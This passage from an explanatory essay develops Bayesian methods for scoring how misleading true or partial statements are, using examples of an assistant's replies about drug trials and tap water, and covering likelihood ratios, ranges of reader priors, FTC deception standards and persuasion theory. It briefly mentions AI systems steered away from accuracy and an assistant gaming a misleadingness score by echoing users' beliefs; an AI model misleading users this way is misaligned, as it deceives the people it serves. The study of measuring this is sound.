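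The sentence slightly raised the sceptic's belief in the truth, but what readers inferred from the choice of "some" lowered every reader's belief in it. Scontras and colleagues suggest measuring this inference by comparing the pragmatic listener's belief with the belief the same listener would hold if they took the sentence literally. Taken literally, "some" would raise the sceptic's belief in "all three" from 0.03 to 0.30, because it rules out zero successes. Wondering why the assistant didn't say "all" brings it back down to 0.09. By the same comparison, belief falls from 0.33 to 0.11 for the undecided reader and from 0.91 to 0.83 for the optimist.

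## Scoring a text without choosing one prior

The sentence "some of the three trials found a benefit" moves the undecided reader away from the truth and the sceptic towards it. A researcher who publishes a single score for that sentence has therefore picked a reader, whether or not they say so. To avoid picking one, the researcher can leave the prior out of the calculation, or run the calculation for many priors and report only the results that hold for all of them.

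### Comparing interpretations

The easiest way to leave out the prior is to describe in words what a reader would conclude. Yi (2026) does this in *RCMN* for public messages such as politicians' posts, defining misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the message is literally true. In one example, a post gives accurate figures for a US poverty measure under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Readers would likely conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's raised it. The evidence doesn't support this once the pandemic and temporary relief programmes, which the post underplays, are taken into account. For the drug trials, the likely interpretation would be "at least one trial failed" and the warranted one "all three worked", so the sentence would count as misleading.

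Yi doesn't state a prior, but priors still affect the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, helped build the dataset by proposing labels for 2,216 fact-checked messages, including each one's likely interpretation. Human annotators then checked whether that interpretation followed from the message. The model's interpretations depended on an assumed reader, and the annotators brought their own beliefs to the check. The post might not lead a reader who knows about the relief programmes to blame Biden's policies, and a reader who already blamed them would have done so without it. Yi accepts that the labels don't represent every possible reader.

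In a separate test, five models saw only the message and a short description of its context, and wrote down the likely interpretation. Between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the dataset's label. This is good evidence that models and annotators imagine similar readers, but weak evidence about what people conclude, because the labels came from a model and its checkers, not from a sample of readers. The dataset also contains only 63 messages labelled as not misleading, so it provides little evidence about whether the method correctly identifies harmless ones. The models recognised these messages poorly, with F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.39 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms).

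Annotators could make their unstated priors explicit with little effort by writing down what they would have believed without the post. If they already believed an interpretation, the post did not cause that belief.

### Publishing the likelihood ratio

When a claim is either true or false and readers agree on the likelihoods, a text multiplies every reader's odds on the claim by the same number. A researcher can publish that number and let others supply the prior. The true report about daily testing of the town's safe tap water multiplies the odds of the false claim that the water is unsafe by 4, which gives the critical prior of 0.2.

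The ratio also determines the direction of the effect for every reader. If two people agree on how probable each piece of evidence is in each of two states, no evidence can raise one person's belief in a state and lower the other's. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, credit this result to a 2013 paper by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff.

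Disagreement can still grow after a report. Readers who start at 0.02 and 0.10 end at 0.08 and 0.31, so the gap between them grows from 0.08 to 0.23. Yet Kartik and colleagues prove that both readers should expect evidence to narrow the gap on average. If the report has a probability of 0.4 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the reader at 0.02 expects a gap of about 0.074, slightly less than the original 0.08. But that average includes the case in which the report never appears, and a score concerns only the text the reader saw.

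Likelihood ratios avoid two problems that arise in scoring replies to individual users. First, if each report in a week has a ratio of 4, each scores 4 in whatever order they arrive, and three independent reports together score 64. The last report doesn't look harmless just because the earlier ones had already caused most of the change in the reader's belief. Second, the false reply "Yes, it's unsafe" scores the same for a user who was already convinced as for an undecided one, so an assistant can't lower its misleadingness score by telling people what they already think.

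The ratio doesn't show whether anyone ends up misled, because that still depends on the prior. A single ratio also applies to all readers only if they agree on the likelihoods, and they may not. A resident who sees daily testing as a sign of a careful council might think the report half as likely if the water is unsafe as if it is safe. That resident's belief that the water is unsafe would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, while an equally undecided neighbour's rose to 0.80.

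### When one claim covers several states

The guarantee about direction also fails when "not all three succeeded" stands for zero, one or two successes. The table shows the likelihood ratio for "all" against "not all" for three readers who each assume the speaker shares their prior. A ratio below 1 means the sentence lowers belief in the truth.

| Reader | Chance of "some" if all three succeeded | Chance of "some" if not all did | Ratio for "all" | Ratio if the speaker assumes an even prior |
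|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Optimist | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Sceptic | 0.23 | 0.07 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

If not all succeeded, the chance that a speaker says "some" is an average over zero, one and two successes, weighted by how likely the reader thinks each outcome is. The sceptic puts almost all the weight on zero, where nobody could truthfully say "some", which lowers the average and pushes the sceptic's ratio above 1.

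The chance that the speaker says "some" when all three succeeded varies because each reader imagines a speaker with a different prior. To an optimist, "some" already suggests "all", so a speaker who shares that prior has less reason to say "all". The last column removes this effect by making the speaker assume an even prior. The optimist's ratio then falls from 0.53 to 0.28, which makes the sentence look almost twice as damaging, while the sceptic's ratio hardly changes.

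Publishing one likelihood per state solves the averaging problem, because readers can combine the likelihoods with their own priors. For "some", the likelihoods are 0, 1, 1 and 0.25. The 0.25 still depends on the prior the speaker is supposed to assume, so the researcher has to publish that prior too.

### News that is good or bad for every prior

A list of likelihoods can also show whether a text moves all readers' beliefs in the same direction. The economist Paul Milgrom worked out the condition in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a paper about markets. The paper considers states ordered from low to high, such as the quality of a product, and defines one message as more favourable than another if it leaves readers more optimistic whatever their prior. The only exceptions are priors that put all their probability on a single state, which no evidence can change. "More optimistic" means that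 for every cutoff, the probability that the state is above it is at least as high, and for some cutoff it is higher.

Checking every prior directly is impossible, but Milgrom proves that it is enough to compare the states in pairs. Message *x* is more favourable than message *y* if and only if, for every higher state *h* and lower state *l*,

$$\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid l)} > \frac{P(y \mid h)}{P(y \mid l)}$$

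The condition is necessary because a reader who starts out evenly split between two states, with no probability on any other, has posterior odds equal to the likelihood ratio. If the inequality fails for some pair of states, the reader evenly split between them is a counterexample.

To see why it is sufficient, draw a line anywhere across the states and let *g* be any prior with some probability on each side. Multiply out the inequality for each pair with *h* above the line and *l* below it, weight the pair by *g*(*h*)*g*(*l*), and add up:

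$$\sum_{h}\sum_{l} g(h)\,g(l)\,\Big[P(x \mid h)\,P(y \mid l) - P(x \mid l)\,P(y \mid h)\Big] > 0$$

Every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive whatever the weights are. Rearranging this inequality shows that the odds of being above the line are higher after *x* than after *y*. This result doesn't depend on the prior, because the prior affects only the weights.

Milgrom calls a message neutral if it is equally probable in every state, because it then leaves every prior unchanged. If silence is neutral, a sentence is good news when its likelihoods rise from the lowest state to the highest, and bad news when they fall. The likelihoods of "some" rise from 0 to 1, stay there, and then drop to 0.25. Compared with silence, the sentence therefore does not move all priors in the same direction, and the example of the sceptic and the undecided reader is not a quirk of the chosen numbers.

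Knowing a little about the readers can restore a common direction of belief change. If regulators have approved the drug and everyone takes this to mean that at least one trial succeeded, only the likelihoods 1, 1 and 0.25 still matter. These never rise as the number of successes increases, so no such reader becomes more confident that all three trials succeeded, and anyone with some belief in a mixed result becomes less confident. The researcher needs to know only that readers rule out zero successes, not what probabilities they give the other outcomes.

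Another option is to compare "some" with what else the assistant could have said, such as "all". The likelihoods of "all" are 0, 0, 0 and 0.75, and by Milgrom's condition (with "at least as large" in place of "larger") no reader ends up less confident in the truth after "all" than after "some", whatever their prior. The criticism of "some" is fair because "all" is just as brief. It would be less fair if the alternative were a page of results, because a complete account of the truth beats any summary, and that comparison would make every summary look bad.

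The assumption that silence is neutral can also fail. In Milgrom's example of a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them, a buyer who can tell that he is hiding something assumes the worst, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Or suppose the assistant sends unprompted notifications nine times in ten when all three trials succeeded and one time in ten otherwise. Receiving any message is then a sign of success. If the assistant words its messages as before, the likelihoods of "some" for zero, one, two and three successes become 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.225. These never fall as successes increase, so the same message about the same three trials is now good news for every reader.

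### Allowing for a range of priors

Often a researcher has a rough prior, from a survey or a language model, and knows that it could be wrong. *Contamination* turns this doubt into a range of scores. The researcher takes a reference prior *G* and allows any prior of the form

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,G + \varepsilon\,Q$$

where *Q* can be any distribution at all and ε is the share of the reader's belief that the reference might have wrong. Every state then keeps at least 1 − ε times its reference probability. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, uses exactly this set to describe what a persuader knows about an audience. One of the interpretations given there is a reader who has seen the published estimate but only partly trusts it.

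The most extreme posteriors occur when *Q* puts everything on one state, so the range takes two calculations. Let *N* be the probability, under the reference prior, that the truth is one of the false states and the speaker says the sentence. Let *T* be the same for the true state, *t* the likelihood of the sentence in the true state, and *n* its highest likelihood in any false state. Belief in the falsehood then lies between

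$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)N}{(1-\varepsilon)(N+T)+\varepsilon t} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(1-\varepsilon)N+\varepsilon n}{(1-\varepsilon)(N+T)+\varepsilon n}$$

For the trials with an even reference prior, *N* is 0.5, *T* is 0.0625, *t* is 0.25 and *n* is 1. With 20% contamination, the final belief that at least one trial failed is between 0.80 and 0.92, compared with 0.89 without contamination. The table also includes the tap water report for a population with a reference prior of 0.1.

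| Contamination | Trials: belief that at least one failed | Water: belief that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.26 to 0.61 |
| 40% | 0.69 to 0.95 | 0.20 to 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.53 to 0.97 | 0.14 to 0.88 |

The verdict on the trials sentence changes only at about 64% contamination, when the most favourable prior gives "all three" a probability of 0.73, while the verdict on the water report changes at 11%. Researchers could publish this percentage next to each verdict to show readers that "misleading" for the trials is much more robust to changes in the prior than "not misleading" for the water.

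These bounds hold the likelihoods fixed, so the speaker still assumes an even prior while the reader's prior varies. If the speaker instead assumes whatever prior the reader has, the range at 20% widens to 0.75–0.94, and the verdict changes at about 49%.

Contamination of 20% covers fewer readers than one might expect. The contamination needed to cover a given reader is 1 minus the smallest ratio, over all the states, of the reader's probability to the reference probability. The reader whose real prior on "all three" was 0.80 gave slider answers that put it at 0.66, because the layout of the question pulled them towards an even split. A researcher starting from those answers would need 42% contamination to include the reader's real prior. Starting from the even prior, the researcher would need 96% to include the optimist, who gives zero successes a probability of 0.01. The range from 0.80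 to 0.92 does not cover the optimist, whose belief that at least one trial failed ends far below it.

Observed behaviour can sometimes give the range of priors instead. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, imagines a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants, and that the judge convicts when guilt is at least as probable as innocence. The judge's prior probability of guilt must then lie between 20% and 70%. It would be 20% if every convicted defendant was exactly 50% likely to be guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, and 70% if everyone convicted was guilty and those acquitted were 50% likely to be.

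The same arithmetic works for the town. If 40% of residents buy bottled water, and people buy it when they think the tap water is more likely unsafe than safe, the residents' average belief that the tap water is unsafe lies between 0.2 and 0.7. That range is wide, but the purchase data are free to collect and don't depend on how well residents can report their beliefs on a slider.

### Counting the readers a text misleads

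A researcher with many readers can count how many end up believing the falsehood. For a claim with two states and a likelihood ratio that all readers share, these are the readers whose prior for the falsehood was above the critical prior, so the researcher needs to know only whether each reader's prior was above it, not its exact value.

The survey is much easier when it only has to find out whether each person's prior is above the text's critical prior. For the report about daily testing, the researcher can offer each person a choice between a prize if the water turns out to be unsafe and a 20% chance of the same prize. Anyone who prefers to bet on the water has a prior above 0.2. If 30% of people have such a prior, a survey of 376 people estimates that share with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. A text with a likelihood ratio of 19 has a critical prior of 0.05, so it needs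 a new question that offers a 5% chance instead.

The count should separate readers whom the text persuaded from those who already believed the falsehood. In the town split evenly between readers at 0.1 and readers at 0.9, half are above the critical prior of 0.2, but that half already believed the falsehood. Counting only readers whose verdict changes would miss other harm. None of the three readers of the trials sentence crosses 0.5, but two of them end up further from the truth. A count of readers whom the text moves more than, say, 0.05 away from the truth would include both.

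Consumer law has a similar idea. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, set out its test in the 1983 *FTC Policy Statement on Deception*. As the FTC (2016) later restated it, a company deceives people when something it says, does or leaves out would probably mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, so a practice can be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

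In the listener model, this test depends on a reader between the average one and the most gullible. If a researcher decides that a text may mislead at most a fifth of its readers, the deciding reader is the one at the 80th percentile of belief in the falsehood. If 30% of readers start with a belief of 0.4 and the rest with 0.05, that reader ends at 0.73, so the report fails, although it passed with the pooled prior. The phrase "significant minority" doesn't fix a percentage, so a researcher who uses the test has to choose one.

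Materiality is a useful correction to the threshold of 0.5. A parent might switch to bottled water at a 10% chance that the tap water is unsafe. If readers act once their belief passes *t*, the critical prior becomes

$$p^{*} = \frac{t}{t + r\,(1-t)}$$

With *t* at 0.1 and a ratio of 4, this is 0.027. A true report moves a reader who starts at 0.03 to only 0.11. That reader still thinks the water is probably safe, but buys bottled water because of the report. For such readers, the usual threshold would miss nearly all the harm.

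Regulators also have to decide when they need to measure what people conclude. The FTC can sometimes presume that an omission leaves consumers with false beliefs, but for some implied claims it requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers infer them. Similarly, a researcher could skip the survey when every plausible prior leads to the same verdict on a text.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying its deception test to AI systems whose developers deliberately steer answers away from accuracy without telling users. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the proposal counts half-truths as deception, as well as cases where only a "significant minority" of consumers are misled. It is narrower than a misleadingness score because it excludes ordinary errors. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement*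 (2026) explains that developers must disclose a practice more prominently the further it departs from what users would expect. Bayes' rule gives a similar result. A user who is 90% sure that an assistant always gives its best answer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 against that belief to reach even odds, and a user who is 99% sure needs a ratio of 99.

### The worst-case reader

A researcher who wants to protect every reader might score each text by its effect on the reader it misleads most, where readers can have any prior. Suppose the town's water could be safe, contaminated with lead, or contaminated with bacteria. It is safe, and the assistant truthfully says it contains no bacteria. The reader below takes the sentence literally.

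| State | Prior | Likelihood of the sentence | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (true) | 0.04 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Lead | 0.32 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Bacteria | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

Belief in the false claim about lead rises from 0.32 to 0.89, so the threshold verdict is "misleading", with a change score of +0.57, even though the assistant did nothing wrong. The researcher can push the final belief in lead as close to 1 as they like by choosing a reader who gives "safe" even less probability. Choosing the reader this way can make any true sentence fail if it rules out one false state but not another, so almost any partial truth fails. With a level score, saying nothing also fails, because some reader was already sure of a falsehood.

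Part of the trouble comes from scoring one falsehood at a time. The reader in the table became more confident of the truth, from 0.04 to 0.11, even though most of the belief in bacteria moved to lead. Scoring belief in the true state instead gives a much more reasonable test. A sentence lowers no reader's belief in the truth exactly when it is at least as probable in the true state as in every other state. "No bacteria", taken literally, passes. "Some" fails because its likelihood is 0.25 when all three trials succeeded and 1 when one or two did.

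Pragmatic readers make the test strict again. A speaker who knows that the water is safe could say "the water is safe", and with the settings used for the trials would say "no bacteria" only a third of the time. Suppose the reader also thinks that an assistant would never volunteer the word "lead", and so would always say "no bacteria" about water with lead in it. The sentence is then three times as probable if there is lead as if the water is safe. If the water is in fact safe, a reader who was wondering only about lead becomes less confident of the truth. Most partial truths have a fuller alternative that the speaker didn't use, so most of them will fail the test for some reader of this kind.

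A researcher can limit the damage by looking at the size of the worst effect instead of whether one exists. If *r* is the highest likelihood of the text in any false state divided by its likelihood in the true state, the most that any reader's belief in the truth can fall is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}-1}{\sqrt{r}+1}$$

provided that *r* is above 1. For "no bacteria" with the suspicious reader, *r* is 3 and the largest fall is 0.27. For "some" it is 4, and the largest fall is 0.33, for a reader who gives "all three" a probability of two thirds and divides the rest between one and two successes. No prior goes into these figures, and a researcher could set a tolerance and apply it to every text. They still describe a reader who may not exist.

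Limiting the set of priors fixes that. Suppose the reference prior gives safe water a probability of 0.8, and lead and bacteria 0.1 each. With 20% contamination, no reader gives lead a probability above about 0.30 after reading "no bacteria". The verdict changes only when contamination reaches 41%, so the assistant's harmless sentence passes unless the researcher thinks the survey could be badly wrong.

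### What a persuader doesn't know

Economists have studied the same uncertainty from the speaker's side. In the standard model of *Bayesian persuasion*, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what evidence the receiver will see in each state of the world. The receiver knows this rule, updates by Bayes' rule and acts. For example, a prosecutor who knows the judge's prior can design evidence just strong enough to make the judge convict.

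Rosenthal's prosecutor should plan for the lowest plausible prior, 0.2, by recommending conviction for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. The recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.25, or 4, and so a critical prior of 0.2, both the same as for the report about daily testing. The design is fragile because if the judge's prior were really 0.15, the recommendation would raise it only to 0.41, and the judge would never convict.

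The persuader's worst case is the opposite of the scorer's. When priors lie between 0.2 and 0.7, the prosecutor worries about the judge at 0.2, who is hardest to convince. Someone scoring a misleading text with the same ratio worries about the reader at 0.7, whose belief rises to 0.90. Anyone borrowing a method from this literature must therefore reverse its worst case to protect readers.

In Kosterina's model, the sender chooses the evidence first, and the receiver's prior is then the one in the contamination set that hurts the sender most. With two states, that prior is the same whatever evidence the sender picks, but with more states it generally depends on the evidence. Rosenthal finds a similar result for many states and two possible actions. The same difficulty arises in scoring, so a single "worst-case reader" can't serve as a standard test. The reader in the contamination set whom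 "no bacteria" misleads most puts the extra belief on lead, while the reader whom "no lead" misleads most puts it on bacteria. The researcher has to find the worst prior again for each text, and a ranking of texts by worst-case score compares their effects on different readers.

Kosterina also shows that a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior hedges by recommending the sender's preferred action in more states but with a lower probability. When a prosecutor is trying to persuade a judge, this can lead the judge to sometimes convict completely innocent defendants, which would never happen if the prosecutor knew the judge's prior and had the same one. But the receiver is better off with a sender who doesn't know the prior than with one who does. That supports keeping users' estimated priors away from the assistant that writes the replies. The result is theoretical, though, and assumes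 a sender who commits to a rule in advance and wants one action whatever the truth is.

A reader may also learn from other sources. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) keeps the prior fixed and known, but the sender is unsure what else the receiver will learn. In its example, a defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, and guilty of a misdemeanour or of a felony with probability 1/4 each. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 2/3 probable, and gives longer sentences when a felony is more likely. If the judge had no other source of information, the prosecutor would say "guilty" for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones, which puts the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 2/3. A hostile witness can defeat this strategy by revealing a felony on rare occasions, because when the witness reveals nothing, the judge's belief falls just below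 2/3 and the judge acquits.

In Dworczak and Pavan's solution, the sender first keeps only the plans that do as well as possible in the worst case, then picks the one that does best in the situation the sender considers most plausible. Under this solution, the prosecutor admits when a defendant is innocent but doesn't say whether a guilty one committed a misdemeanour or a felony.

A researcher comparing texts can use the same order. With unrestricted priors, "no bacteria" and "no lead" tie, because each leaves some reader almost certain of a falsehood. If the most plausible reader assigns probability 0.80 to safe water, 0.15 to bacteria and 0.05 to lead, then "no bacteria" leaves that reader thinking there is a 6% chance that the water is unsafe, and "no lead" leaves them thinking there is a 16% chance. The researcher needs an ordinary prior like this one to find that "no bacteria" is better.

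Fixing the prior also limits how far outside information can mislead people. Readers who start with a belief of 0.1 that the water is unsafe need outside evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 2.25 to reach 0.2, the belief from which the report about daily testing would take them to even odds. If the water is safe, the chance that such evidence reaches them is at most 1/2.25, or 44%, because the evidence must be at least 2.25 times as probable if the water is unsafe, and no probability exceeds 1. This limit applies only if readers are right about how the evidence came to them. If a neighbour passes on every worrying story and none of the reassuring ones, and readers believe they are hearing a fair sample, far more than 44% of them can end up above 0.2.
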